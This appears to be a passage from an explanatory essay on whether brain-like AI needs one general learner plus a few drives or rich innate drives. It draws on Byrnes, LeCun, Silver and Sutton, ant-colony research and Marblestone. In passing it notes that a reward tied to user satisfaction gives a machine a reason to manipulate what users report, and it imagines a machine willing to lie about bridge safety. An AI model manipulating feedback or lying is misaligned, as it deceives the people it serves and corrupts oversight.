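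Byrnes expects scaling and debugging to add only a couple of years once someone has the right algorithms. When pressed for a date, he says he expects superintelligent brain-like AI, a higher bar than human level, in 5 to 25 years. He says it could also arrive earlier or later than that.

### What brain proportions can show

Byrnes finds it strongly suggestive that the learning subsystem takes up so much of the human brain. He compares species by the share of brain volume that belongs to the telencephalon, a region that mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum:

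| Animal | Telencephalon's share of brain volume |
|---|---|
| Humans | 87% |
| Chimpanzees | 79% |
| Certain parrots | 77% |
| Chickens | 51% |
| Crocodiles | 45% |
| Frogs | 22% |

He concludes that recognisably intelligent and flexible behaviour needs a massively scaled-up learning subsystem. Parrots are the best evidence for this. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago, so parrots and chimpanzees probably evolved their large telencephalons independently, and both behave with unusual flexibility.

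The percentages don't show how much the steering subsystem contributes. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. On these figures, the human telencephalon is about 3.3 times as large and the rest of the brain is nearly twice as large. The rest includes the cerebellum, which Byrnes counts as part of the learning subsystem, so the table doesn't show whether the steering circuits grew or by how much.

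The table also can't establish that the telencephalon learns from scratch. It could look the same if, as Cosmides and Tooby argue, intelligence came from many specialised programs, because a cleverer animal would then need more tissue to hold them.

### LeCun's hardwired costs

Yann LeCun arrived at a similar division while designing a machine. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he wanted to explain how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when self-driving systems need vast numbers of examples and trials. He argues that the teenager already has a world model, a learned ability to predict what will happen next, and so knows without trying it that taking a bend too fast will end badly. At least for skills learned after infancy, this also answers the commenter who thought that people's fast learning must come from stronger innate priors.

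In LeCun's design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world and an actor module proposes a sequence of actions. A world model predicts the resulting states, and a cost module scores each one for discomfort. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total score, carries out the first action and starts again. A configurator sets up the other modules for each task, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs.

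The cost module contains the drives. Its hardwired part, the intrinsic cost, can't change through learning, while a trainable part called the critic learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The cost of a state s is

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + u_kIC_k(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + v_lTC_l(s)

Each IC is a hardwired drive, each TC is a learned one, and the weights u and v determine how much each counts. In the simplest version, the critic looks up a past state in memory, predicts the intrinsic cost that followed, and adjusts itself to reduce the square of its error. A robot whose only relevant drive is an aversion to heat could learn this way to dislike the sight of a glowing ring. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, also assign the influence of culture, norms and other people to the critic, so the hardwired part doesn't have to contain them.

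Suppose a kitchen robot has one drive against heat and another against a low battery. The short way to its charger passes close to a flame and scores 8 for heat and 1 for battery. The long way scores 0 for heat and 3 for battery. The robot multiplies each score by a weight and picks the route with the lower total. If both weights are 1, the short way totals 9 and the long way 3, so the robot takes the long way. If the configurator raises the battery weight to 5, the totals become 13 and 15, and the robot passes the flame even though its drives haven't changed. LeCun warns that complex adjustments of this kind could make the basic drives hard to control, including any meant for safety.

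He leaves the number of hardwired drives a machine needs unspecified, as k, but suggests roughly a dozen, including aversions to damage and wasted power, a drive to stand up and walk, curiosity, pleasure in human company and discomfort at human pain. He argues that an objective is much simpler to engineer than a complete behaviour and works better in unexpected conditions, because the machine can find a new way to meet it.

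LeCun expects the learner to be the difficult part, and he calls designing and training world models the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. His paper proposes a design and doesn't report a working system. It leaves open whether the world model can learn abstract concepts from video and how the configurator could learn to break a complex task into smaller goals. Byrnes is more worried about the drives. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that the design could produce kind and controllable machines only if someone solves a hard technical problem with the intrinsic cost.

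### Whether one reward could be enough

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposed an even shorter list. It hypothesises that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". A simple goal in a complex world can require many skills. For example, an agent whose only reward was a shop's profit would do better if it could read contracts, predict demand, negotiate with suppliers and tell when a customer was annoyed. Its designers wouldn't have to give it a separate drive for any of these skills.

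LeCun's paper argues that reward is not enough. Rewards carry little information, as Turing had noticed, so a system that learns only from them needs a huge number of trials. Dawid and LeCun estimate that reinforcement learning provides a few bits of information for some samples, while prediction provides millions of bits per sample. In LeCun's design, most learning therefore comes from prediction, and reward plays a relatively minor role.

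This is a strong objection to training a machine on reward alone. It is weaker against the hypothesis itself, because an agent could learn to predict if good predictions helped it get more reward. But the hypothesis gives little indication of how long that would take. Evolution produced intelligent animals by selecting for something like a single measure, reproductive success, but it took hundreds of millions of years and enormous populations.

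Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, turned the idea into a plan for building agents. They think human data will run out as a source of progress, and that agents should learn mostly from long streams of their own experience. They think rewards should come from measurable effects in the world, because if a human expert judges plans in advance, the agent can't discover anything better than the expert would recognise. For example, a health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

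They accept that an agent with one fixed reward would be hard to direct towards whatever a user wants. They suggest using a neural network to produce the reward from both the user's requests and signals from the environment. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user later reports being unhappy with the results, that feedback changes the combination. The measurements are then a means to the top-level goal of satisfying the user.

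So the proposals differ in how many drives they need and in what sets them:

| Proposal | Number of drives | What sets them |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell | An initial reward function, possibly very simple | The designer, with learning refining it |
| Byrnes | An unknown but perhaps short list for intelligence, plus any extras | The designer |
| LeCun | k, with about a dozen examples | The designer, permanently |
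| *Reward is enough* | One, in principle | The environment or the designer |
| Silver and Sutton | One top-level goal and many changeable signals | A learned network, guided by the user |

LeCun disagrees most sharply with Silver and Sutton about whether the reward function should change. LeCun wants the hardwired part to be immutable so that the machine can't drift towards bad behaviour. Silver and Sutton want the reward to adapt so that users can correct it when it turns out to be wrong. Both worries are reasonable, because a mistake in an immutable reward is permanent, while a reward that depends on a user's satisfaction gives the machine a reason to influence what the user reports.

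Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof as an early sign that learning from experience works. The system started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its drive to produce proofs that the checker accepts belongs to Byrnes's category C, since no animal has that drive. Silver and Sutton also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which rewarded a language model for solving problems and found that it developed advanced strategies without being taught them.

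These results show that one simple reward can produce a lot of skill when a computer can check the answers. They are weaker evidence for a general learner that starts from nothing. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and DeepSeek's model had already learned from human text, so supporters of the human-data view can cite both as support. AlphaZero is a purer case because it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. But Silver and Sutton concede that agents of that kind never progressed from closed problems with precise rewards to the open-ended problems of the real world. *The Shape of the Ask*, a newsletter essay, reports that Silver restated the case for a general learner in an April 2026 interview with WIRED.

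### Whether this is the triune brain again

A division between old drives and a clever cortex sounds like the triune brain, a theory that the neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed and the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. In this theory, the brain evolved in layers, with a "lizard brain" at the bottom, a limbic system for emotion around it, and the neocortex on top. Neuroscientists have rejected it because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three layers, and because it groups brain parts in ways that match neither their functions nor how they develop in the embryo.

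Byrnes agrees that the theory is wrong and admits that his own looks similar, but he says his division doesn't depend on one part being older than the other. He thinks early vertebrates already had a simple learning subsystem and a simple steering subsystem, and that both have grown more elaborate since. He suspects the arrangement is older still. Fruit flies send smell signals to both the mushroom body, which learns, and the lateral horn, which handles innate responses, much as mammals send visual signals to both the cortex and the brainstem. He also criticises others who describe two subsystems, such as the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins, for keeping the terms "old brain" and "new brain".

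This answers the evolutionary objection, but the objection about grouping is harder to dismiss. Byrnes still has to classify each part of the brain correctly as learning or hardwired, and people who share his general picture disagree about the amygdala. Byrnes counts it as part of the learning subsystem. LeCun compares it to his intrinsic cost, which can't learn. Cannell thinks it clearly relies on learning but must get some initial values from the genes. If Cannell is right, a builder can't treat the amygdala as purely learned or purely hardwired, and would have to find out which of its values are present at birth.

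## The ant-colony analogy and how far it goes

One reason to expect a fairly simple recipe for human-level AI comes from ant colonies, which do complicated things although their members are simple. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. No ant understands the colony's task.
2. The colony does the task anyway.
3. Neurons stand to a brain as ants stand to a colony.
4. So someone who wants to build a mind needs simple units and the rules by which they interact, and doesn't need a design for the whole.

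Most of the trouble is in step 4, because the rules could themselves be long, or very hard to find.

### Aunt Hillary

The best-known version of the comparison is Hofstadter's *Ant Fugue* (1979), a comic dialogue in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. An anteater tells his friends about Aunt Hillary, an ant colony with whom he has long conversations. He draws trails in moist ground with a stick, the ants follow them and gradually form new trails, and he reads the new trails as the colony's reply. Achilles supposes that some of the ants must be very smart. The anteater answers that all of them are "as dumb as can be", and that Achilles is confusing the ants with the colony. The Tortoise then points out that nobody thinks a person needs intelligent brain cells to hold an intelligent conversation.

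The Tortoise is right that an intelligent whole doesn't need intelligent parts, as the human brain shows. But Hofstadter made up Aunt Hillary, the talking ant colony, so she is no evidence about what real ants can do. Any conclusion about what someone building human-level AI needs would also require further argument.

### Colonies without a leader

The biology comes largely from Deborah Gordon, a Stanford biologist who studies ants. In the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute interview *Where ant colonies keep their brains*, she explains that no ant tells the others what to do, just as no neuron directs the other neurons. Most ants can't see. They touch and smell each other with their antennae, and decide what to do next based on how often these encounters have happened recently.

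The harvester ants Gordon studies live in the desert and eat seeds. A forager waits in the nest until it has met enough ants coming back with food, and then it goes out. Gordon compares this to a neuron, which fires when other neurons stimulate it often enough. The returning ants don't communicate where they found their seeds. They don't need to, because wind and rain make seeds plentiful everywhere at once, so if ants are finding seeds in one direction, there are probably seeds in the others too.

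A colony can also keep a trace of the past that no single ant has. Gordon describes her experiments in the World Economic Forum's *Your brain has more in common with an ant colony*. She put out toothpicks that workers had to clear away, blocked trails, or created disturbances that the patrolling ants tried to repel. Each change directly affected only one group of workers, but the other groups changed their activity too, because ants decide whether to work partly from how often they meet ants doing other jobs. When she stopped after a few days, the colonies kept behaving as if the disruptions were continuing, because the ants had switched jobs and places and the old pattern of meetings took a while to return.

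Older colonies were steadier than young ones when disturbed. They had more ants but not older ones, since an ant lives for at most a year and a colony for 20 to 30. The likely explanation, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *Self-Awareness and Control in Decentralized Systems* (2005), is that an ant in a large colony meets more nestmates and so gets a better sample of what the colony is doing.

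This supports the first two steps of the argument well, at least for the problem of how many ants should do each job.

### Two paths to food

Many other species use scent trails. As Mitchell describes it, foragers set out in random directions, and one that finds food lays a trail of pheromone, a signalling chemical, on its way home. Other ants that come across the trail are likely to follow it, especially if it is strong, and they add to it if they find the food. The trail fades if no ant renews it. The blog post *QOTD ant trails and intelligent design* (2011) adds that the shortest path ends up with the most pheromone, and a small calculation shows why.

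Suppose two paths lead from a nest to the same food, and an ant can make two round trips on the short path in the time it takes to make one on the long path. Call that time a round. In each round, 100 ants choose between the paths in proportion to the scent on them, and every round trip leaves one unit of scent. Half of the old scent evaporates each round, so for each path:

scent after this round = ½ × scent after the last round + round trips made this round

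At first there is no scent, and the ants split evenly. The 50 ants on the short path make 100 trips and the other 50 make 50 trips. The short path now has 100 of the 150 units, so about 67 ants choose it in the second round, and so on:

| Round | Ants on the short path | Ants on the long path | Scent on the short path | Scent on the long path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 67 | 33 | 183 | 58 |
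| 3 | 76 | 24 | 243 | 53 |
| 4 | 82 | 18 | 286 | 45 |
| 5 | 86 | 14 | 316 | 36 |

In the sixth round, 90 ants take the short path. None of them has compared the two distances, and an ant on the short path doesn't need to know the long one exists.

Evaporation slightly strengthens the colony's preference for the short path and helps the colony abandon that path if it becomes blocked. In round 5, 86 ants take the short path, compared with 80 without evaporation. Suppose a fallen branch blocks the short path after that round. With evaporation, the scent there drops from 316 units to about 10 within five rounds. Without it, the nearly 700 units built up by the end of round 5 would remain and keep drawing ants to a dead end. But if the scent evaporated too quickly, the trail would disappear before the next ant arrived.

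The model also fails if the ants find the long path first and all the scent is there, because the short path's share of the scent is then zero and no ant will ever try it. Some ants have to ignore the trail now and then, and Mitchell lists randomness among the things such systems need. So even this toy colony needs a suitable evaporation rate and amount of wandering, and somebody or something has to set them.

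### An anthill that plays Hex

Bishop, Nasuto and colleagues, in *Playing HeX with Aunt Hilary*, complain that Hofstadter is "notably short on detail" about how a colony could converse, and they tried to build a system in the spirit of his talking colony. Researchers in swarm intelligence, a branch of AI that solves problems with many simple interacting agents, had until then mostly worked on optimisation problems, which can be technically difficult but are conceptually straightforward. Bishop and colleagues wanted a task that needs strategy and planning, so they chose Hex, a board game in which two players take turns filling six-sided cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board.

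They report that populations of simple ant-like agents can play a strong game. The agents were better at long-range strategy than at tactics, and the team improved their tactics by having several populations interact to look ahead. They don't claim to have shown that ants could hold a conversation.

A program that plays Hex is much better evidence than a dialogue about a talking anthill, because people can test it by playing against it. But it is awkward evidence for step 4, because Bishop and colleagues organised the agents for this one game, and somebody had to work out that several populations would plan better than one. Those decisions are at least part of a design for the whole. Hex also has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike conversation.

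### Ants and people with the same puzzle

Measuring how much ability a group adds is usually hard because the group and its members have different problems. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap*, a survey of research on things that move in groups, points out that a neuron deals with chemicals and electrical currents while a brain deals with the outside world, so no test could be given to both.

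Ofer Feinerman's group at the Weizmann Institute found a task that both a single ant and a group of ants can attempt. Feinerman became interested when longhorn crazy ants nesting under a colleague's house carried cat food across the floor, according to CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*. These ants are about 3 millimetres long and carry large loads together, which hardly any other animals except people do. So Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave ants and people the same puzzle at different sizes in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*.

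The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) tested ants and people on moving a large T-shaped object through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The obvious first move, pushing the long end of the T into the first slit, is wrong. Ants worked alone or in groups of about seven or about 80, and people worked alone or in groups of six to nine or 26. The people were volunteers, while the ants took part because they mistook the object for food and wanted it in their nest. Some human groups wore surgical masks and sunglasses and were not allowed to speak or gesture, so that they could communicate only by pulling on the load, as the ants mostly do.

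Giancotti reports in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* that very few single ants ever solved the puzzle. Groups of about seven ants solved it roughly half the time, and groups of about 80 always did if they had enough tries. About 60 per cent of people working alone solved it in under 13 attempts, compared with about 75 per cent of human groups that could talk and about 17 per cent of silent ones. People did better than ants on average, though the best ant groups beat the worst human groups.

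The researchers closely reproduced the ants' performance with simulated ants that follow a very short rule. An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds. After that it mostly pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving, and this tendency is stronger in larger groups. With 80 ants on the load, one ant's change of direction makes hardly any difference, so the load keeps going, slides along any wall it hits, and eventually reaches an opening. A small group changes direction more easily and wanders back and forth. Dreyer and colleagues describe the large group's persistence as a short-term memory. The Weizmann Institute goes further in its announcement, calling the ants' behaviour calculated and strategic. That seems too generous, because the simulated ants do about as well without calculating anything about the maze.

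Silent groups of people also went along with the load's movement once it had started, and they did worse than people working alone. In Nautilus' *The collective power of ants*, Feinerman explains that each person understands the puzzle and has a different idea of the right moves, so the group finds it hard to agree and often settles on a bad choice. Ants did better in groups while these people did worse, although both had much the same means of communication. This supports the idea that a group's ability depends heavily on how its members interact. It also means that a rule can work well for one kind of unit and badly for another, so a builder couldn't expect the ants' rule to help units that differ from ants.

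### Evolution's share of the work

Yudkowsky briefly objects to step 4 in *Worse Than Random* (2008), a blog post mainly about why adding randomness to an algorithm can't be a source of power. He points out that evolution selected ant colonies as colonies, though people talk as if solitary ants had once come together and a working colony had popped out. "Optimization didn't just magically happen when the ants came together," he writes. On this view, the ants' rules are simple to follow but result from a very long search, and anyone who starts with "simple units plus the right rules" assumes that the search has already been done.

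A reader commenting on *Worse Than Random* pointed out that workers mostly don't reproduce, so selection on colonies is really selection on the queen and the drones. It therefore doesn't require the disputed idea that evolution favours whatever is good for a group. This correction doesn't weaken the objection.

Gordon, whose work supplies most of the analogy's biology, agrees with Yudkowsky about this. She says in the Wu Tsai interview that natural selection shapes how ants and neurons interact because the outcome has a function. Her evidence, as reported in National Geographic's *How Anternet succeeds by showing restraint*, is that harvester colonies that hold back from foraging seem to produce more daughter colonies, and the daughters forage in much the same way as their parents. The nests are far apart, so the daughters are unlikely to have copied the habit. Selection can act on a foraging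 style that varies between colonies, passes down to daughter colonies and affects how many of them there are.

Some patterns in an ant colony's behaviour may be by-products of rules that evolved for another reason. Cole (2002), in *Evolution of Self-Organized Systems*, studied the cycles of activity and rest that appear in some colonies. When he selected for one aspect of the system in a computer model, the distinctive cycles appeared as well. This gives slight support to people who hope to get more out of simple rules than they put in.

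Yudkowsky's objection shows that somebody has to find the rules, but not that the rules are long or that people would need as much time as evolution did. The rule for carrying the load is two sentences long, but it wasn't easy to find, even with the ants in plain view. In 2018, *Multi-robot replication of ant collective towing behaviours* still described the behaviour behind cooperative transport as poorly understood, and Feinerman has been studying his ants for more than ten years. Researchers who want the learning rules of the cortex have a harder job, because they can't observe thoughts as directly as they can observe ants.

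### What "emergence" leaves out

People often say that an ant colony's abilities emerge from the ants and that intelligence emerges from neurons. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky objects to using "emergence" as an explanation. He accepts "emerges from" when a specific model follows, as when chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms according to quantum electrodynamics. But someone who learns only that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon" can't make any new predictions.

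*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* defends the word "emergence". Calling something emergent means that it has properties its parts lack, and that these properties come from interactions between the parts. This gives some information because it rules out, for example, a colony with a clever ant in charge.

Knowing that performance is emergent gives a builder far too little information, though. The success of the 80 ants and the failure of the silent people both emerged from interactions, so someone who knew only that group performance is emergent could not have predicted which group would improve. The rule about pulling towards the nest and then following the load can be used to predict this for ants, because one can simulate it with seven ants and with 80 and compare the results. The equivalent for the brain would be a learning rule that could run on a computer and learn about as well as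 a person does. Cannell and Byrnes describe what such a rule would have to achieve, but they don't have the rule.

### Ants are not neurons

One problem with step 3 of the argument is that an ant has a brain. A Sahara desert ant seems to remember how far it has walked from the nest, and a harvester ant goes back to search near the place where it last searched. When colonies of *Temnothorax* ants look for a new home, each scout judges a site for itself before leading a nestmate there, and National Geographic's *Madness of crowds* reports that single ants choose better than colonies when one site is clearly superior. CORDIS reports that when Feinerman's ants carry a load, collective motion gets it over rocks but would leave it stuck in dead ends if individual ants that know the way home didn't pull it out.

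So some of the colony's intelligence comes from inside the ants, and copying only their interactions would miss it. This may not set colonies apart from brains, because neurons aren't simple units either. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) stresses how diverse they are.

Ants also have interests of their own. Feinerman calls the colony a tightly knit family of sisters, which is mostly true, but *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* (Strassmann and Queller, 2007) describes workers who try to produce sons and other workers who stop them. Neurons have no offspring to compete over. Some of an ant's rules may therefore exist to manage conflicts that a brain doesn't have, and those rules would be useless in a machine.

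The most important difference between colonies and brains is how they learn. Gordon argues that memory works similarly in both, through changes in how the members connect and stimulate each other. The pheromone trail is a fair example, since it strengthens when ants find food and fades when they don't, a little like a synapse. But a trail can only record where food is. The colony in the example could eventually switch to a new short cut if some ants strayed from the trail and found it, but it would never learn to do anything other than fetch food, because the ants' rules don't change with experience. A person's cortex can learn to read, play chess or speak Portuguese, none of which evolution prepared it for. The learner-plus-drives view needs units that can learn nearly anything, and ant colonies are no evidence that such units are simple. Artificial neural networks are much better evidence,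 because they consist of very simple units and learn skills that nobody programmed.

### Which part of the brain the ants' rules resemble

The analogy establishes that a group can solve problems none of its members understands, and that the members' rules can be short. An intelligent machine therefore doesn't need intelligent parts, or a central part that understands everything. The analogy doesn't establish that the right rules for a mind are few, or that people will find them easily.

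There is some reason to think that there are many rules. Gordon's harvester ants don't share information about where food is, which suits seeds that turn up everywhere. The turtle ants she studies in the Mexican forest canopy feed on things like nectar, which tends to occur in clusters and may last only a day. They normally won't cross a junction between two stems unless another ant has left pheromone there. If they followed the harvesters' rule, an ant that found a flower would send its nestmates out in every direction, and most would miss it. There are about 15,000 species of ant, and each has rules that fit the way it lives.

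The analogy's implications for AI depend on what the ants' rules correspond to in a brain. If they correspond to the learning rules of neurons, the analogy mildly favours the learner-plus-drives view, since the ants' rules are short and nearly all the ants share them. But "pull towards the nest" and "go out when enough foragers come home with food" don't look much like learning rules. They are innate, they concern particular things that matter to ants, and evolution fitted them to one way of life. In Byrnes's terms, they look more like the contents of the steering subsystem. If that is what they correspond to, evolution had to specify in advance nearly everything that makes a colony competent, which favours the hard-drives view.

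## The case that drives and social values are the hard part

If designers had to specify a machine's drives in as much detail as evolution specified the ants' rules, the drives could take longer to get right than the learning network. People who call drives "the hard part" may mean either that a machine needs a rich set of innate drives to become generally intelligent (the capability claim) or that it needs them to have values people can live with (the values claim).

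Either claim could be true without the other. A machine with one crude drive might design excellent bridges and be willing to lie about their safety. Another machine might need dozens of drives to learn well, even if far fewer would be enough to make it honest.

### Many loss functions in place of one

Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, a research organisation, and used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, has made one of the clearest cases for the capability claim. In December 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that AI researchers have neglected loss functions. A loss function is a rule that scores how wrong a network's output is, and training changes the network to lower that score. Researchers tend to choose mathematically simple ones, such as the error in predicting the next word.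 Marblestone thinks evolution built much more complexity into the brain's loss functions, which he compares to "a lot of Python code". Different brain areas may have different loss functions, which switch on at different stages of development and give each area its own curriculum.

Survival and reproduction would be poor training signals because they come too late; an animal can't learn from its own death. Marblestone argues in Asterisk that evolution produced intermediate rewards for this reason, including rewards for play and exploration, which do the animal little good at the time but teach it skills it will need later.

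The essay describes a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that shows how a curriculum like this could work. The model starts with a simple detector for one object making another move. It labels the likely cause of the motion as a hand, and so learns what hands look like. It also has an innate face detector, and by assuming that eyes tend to look towards hands, it learns to tell where a person is looking. An infant who can do that can attend to whatever a parent is attending to, which helps with imitation. Each stage supplies the training signal for the next, so an infant could not learn about gaze before learning about hands.

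A training signal can also switch off. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, while dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memory. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals and it performs what it has learned. To copy this, a programmer would need a rule that depends on both a learned memory and who the bird is with, which is much more complicated than a sugar detector.

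Marblestone's argument is mostly about efficiency. Patel had asked him why language models have only a fraction of human abilities despite getting far more data than people do. Specialised loss functions could explain how a child learns so much from so little, but a machine with thousands of lifetimes of data may not need to learn as efficiently. So the argument gives good reason to think that rich drives would help a machine, but weaker reason to think it needs them.

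Marblestone calls the idea a "personal hunch" and mentions other explanations. The cortex might be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model is built to predict only what comes next. Or the brain's layout might contain assumptions about the world, such as that objects have surfaces and can hide one another. If either explanation is right, some of the difficulty lies in the learning network, not the drives. He says these possibilities are very hard to tell apart while nobody knows what learning rule the cortex uses or how its areas connect.

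### Sutskever's puzzle

Social drives are harder to explain than an interest in moving objects. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads the company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in 2025 that he finds it mysterious how evolution encodes high-level desires. A liking for the smell of food is easy to understand, because the nose has sensors for the chemicals involved and the genome can include instructions for connecting those sensors to the neurons that signal reward. But people also care about their standing among their peers, which no sensor detects. A large part of the brain has to work it out from words, glances and memories. Sutskever feels sure that this desire is innate and thinks it evolved fairly recently, which makes it even harder to explain.

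Social drives are hardest to explain for anyone who thinks the cortex learns from scratch. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (last revised in 2025), Byrnes imagines an acquaintance, Rita, making a remark about politics that implies he is stupid. He understands the remark through what he has learned about Rita, politics and English, so the genome can't specify in advance which neurons to connect to a circuit for hurt feelings. Learning that connection would require a signal that marks some moments as insulting and others as harmless, and the source of that signal would still need to be explained.

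Sutskever offered one solution and then rejected it. Brain regions are in much the same place in most people, so he suggested that the genome might specify a location in the cortex and make activity there rewarding. Patel replied that in people who are born blind, other senses take over the visual area, and he doubted that such people lose the desires that normally depend on sight. Sutskever's stronger objection was that some children who have had half their brain removed still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. If regions can move like this, the genome can't rely on finding them in a fixed place.

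This is a good argument against a fixed location in the cortex, but it doesn't rule out a fixed circuit deeper in the brain, because that surgery leaves the hypothalamus and brainstem in place. The circuit would still need some way to access the cortex's understanding.

Byrnes admits that there may be no way for genes to attach a drive to a learned concept, in which case he thinks people should reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. The puzzle is therefore also a test of the learner-plus-drives view. If it has no solution, either the concept is partly innate or the drive isn't innate.

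### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Marblestone told Patel that Byrnes essentially has an answer to Sutskever, and explained it with a spider. The brain has a crude innate detector, an innate reaction, and a learned predictor of that reaction:

1. The superior colliculus, the brainstem's own visual centre, detects something small, dark and fast moving towards the body.
2. The person flinches. A group of neurons in the hypothalamus becomes active during the flinch, which also counts as a negative reward.
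3. Another group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex was representing just before it.
4. The cortex has a concept of spiders, which is active when the person sees one and also when someone says the word. Once the predictor has learned to respond to this concept, the word alone can set off the reaction.

A small calculation shows how the predictor finds the right neurons. Suppose it receives signals from only two groups in the cortex, one for spiders and one for the cellar. Each group has a weight, which starts at 0, and the prediction is the sum of the weights of whichever groups are active. A flinch counts as 1 and no flinch as 0. After each event, the weight of every active group changes:

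new weight = old weight + ½ × (flinch − prediction)

| Event | Flinch | Prediction | Spider weight afterwards | Cellar weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the cellar | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cellar without a spider | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Spider in the garden | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Cellar without a spider | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

If a friend now says "there's a spider on your back", the spider group becomes active and the predictor outputs 0.75, although the person doesn't see or feel one. The genome only had to specify the detector, the flinch, and a predictor with access to the cortex, not which neurons would represent spiders.

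An ordinary negative reward would also teach the person to avoid places where spiders had startled them. The predictor goes further by changing what triggers the innate reaction. Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, proposes that the brainstem sometimes responds to the predictor's output as if it were the real event, which would explain how a person can shudder at a sentence.

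The mechanism would easily go wrong without some control over what the predictor learns. In Byrnes's example, a man is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of his vision, and the predictor might learn to treat Taylor Swift as frightening. Byrnes thinks this doesn't happen because the spider detector pulls the man's attention to the spider, which ends the daydream, and because the predictor learns only while he is attending to what he sees. So a machine with the right detector and predictor could still learn the wrong fears if its attention worked differently.

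The same scheme could produce some simple social behaviour. A gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees 13 to 16 hours after hatching, usually its mother but occasionally something else, such as a boot. In his post on symbol grounding, Byrnes suggests that a crude detector in the gosling's brain trains a "mommy" predictor during those hours. The predictor then permanently stops learning, and the gosling gets a reward for staying close to whatever the predictor recognises. This also fits Marblestone's idea of training signals that switch on at particular stages. Byrnes offers the account as a practice exercise and says he hasn't read enough about imprinting to know if it is correct.

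As Asterisk describes the theory, a human brain may have hundreds or even thousands of these predictors, each for a different innate reaction. That would be a lot for an engineer to copy. But general intelligence could require far fewer, because many of the reactions are things like goosebumps and crying.

### Sympathy and the wish for approval

The brainstem can detect a person's own flinch because it happens in their body. Other people's feelings are harder to detect because the brainstem has no access to them. Byrnes proposes that the brain briefly uses predictors of its own feelings to read other people's.

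People often wince when they see a stranger punched in the stomach. Byrnes thinks this happens because the thought "his stomach is getting punched" shares some neurons with "my stomach is getting punched". A predictor that learned to respond to the second thought will therefore respond weakly to the first, and its output gives the brainstem a signal it can use. He calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second and differs from deliberately imagining another person's point of view.

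The brainstem also has to register that the feeling belongs to someone else. Byrnes thinks that innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (another member of the same species). While the signal is on, the brain briefly ignores information from its own body, so any feeling it represents then is probably the other person's.

The reward then depends on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Byrnes gives circuit diagrams and no formula, but the main idea is roughly this:

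social reward = importance × friend-or-enemy value × how pleased the other person seems

One circuit could produce both compassion and spite by multiplying three values: how another person seems to feel, whether they are a friend or an enemy, and how much dealings with them matter. Suppose a woman counts both her neighbour and her boss as friends (+1), but dealings with her boss matter three times as much to her (3 rather than 1). If each seems displeased at a level of −2, her neighbour's displeasure gives her a reward of −2 and her boss's gives her −6. The same displeasure in a rival with a friend-or-enemy value of −1 and an importance of 1 gives her a reward of +2.

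Byrnes thinks the circuit also produces the wish for approval. Eye contact strongly activates the face detectors, and a person who makes eye contact is almost certainly thinking about whoever they are looking at. The circuit is therefore often most active in people when someone else is pleased or displeased with them, and they learn to seek the kind of pleasure that goes with being admired. Byrnes's 2025 post *Social drives 1* divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, which he calls sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation reward.

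This would solve Sutskever's puzzle without a sensor for social standing. It would need detectors for faces and voices, predictors of a person's own feelings, and a way to link the two. The predictors could also explain why people want approval on internet forums, where nobody sees a face. They would learn from meetings in person, then respond to similar thoughts when the person is alone with a screen. A machine that had never met anyone in person might not get that training, even if engineers had copied the circuit correctly.

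### How much of this is conjecture

Byrnes is less confident in the later parts of his account. He describes the innate detectors and the learned predictors as "rock-solid in my mind". He is fairly confident in his ideas about attention and reading other people's feelings, which were newer when he wrote. He calls his proposed circuits for particular social instincts, including sympathy and approval, speculative and "oversimplified at best".

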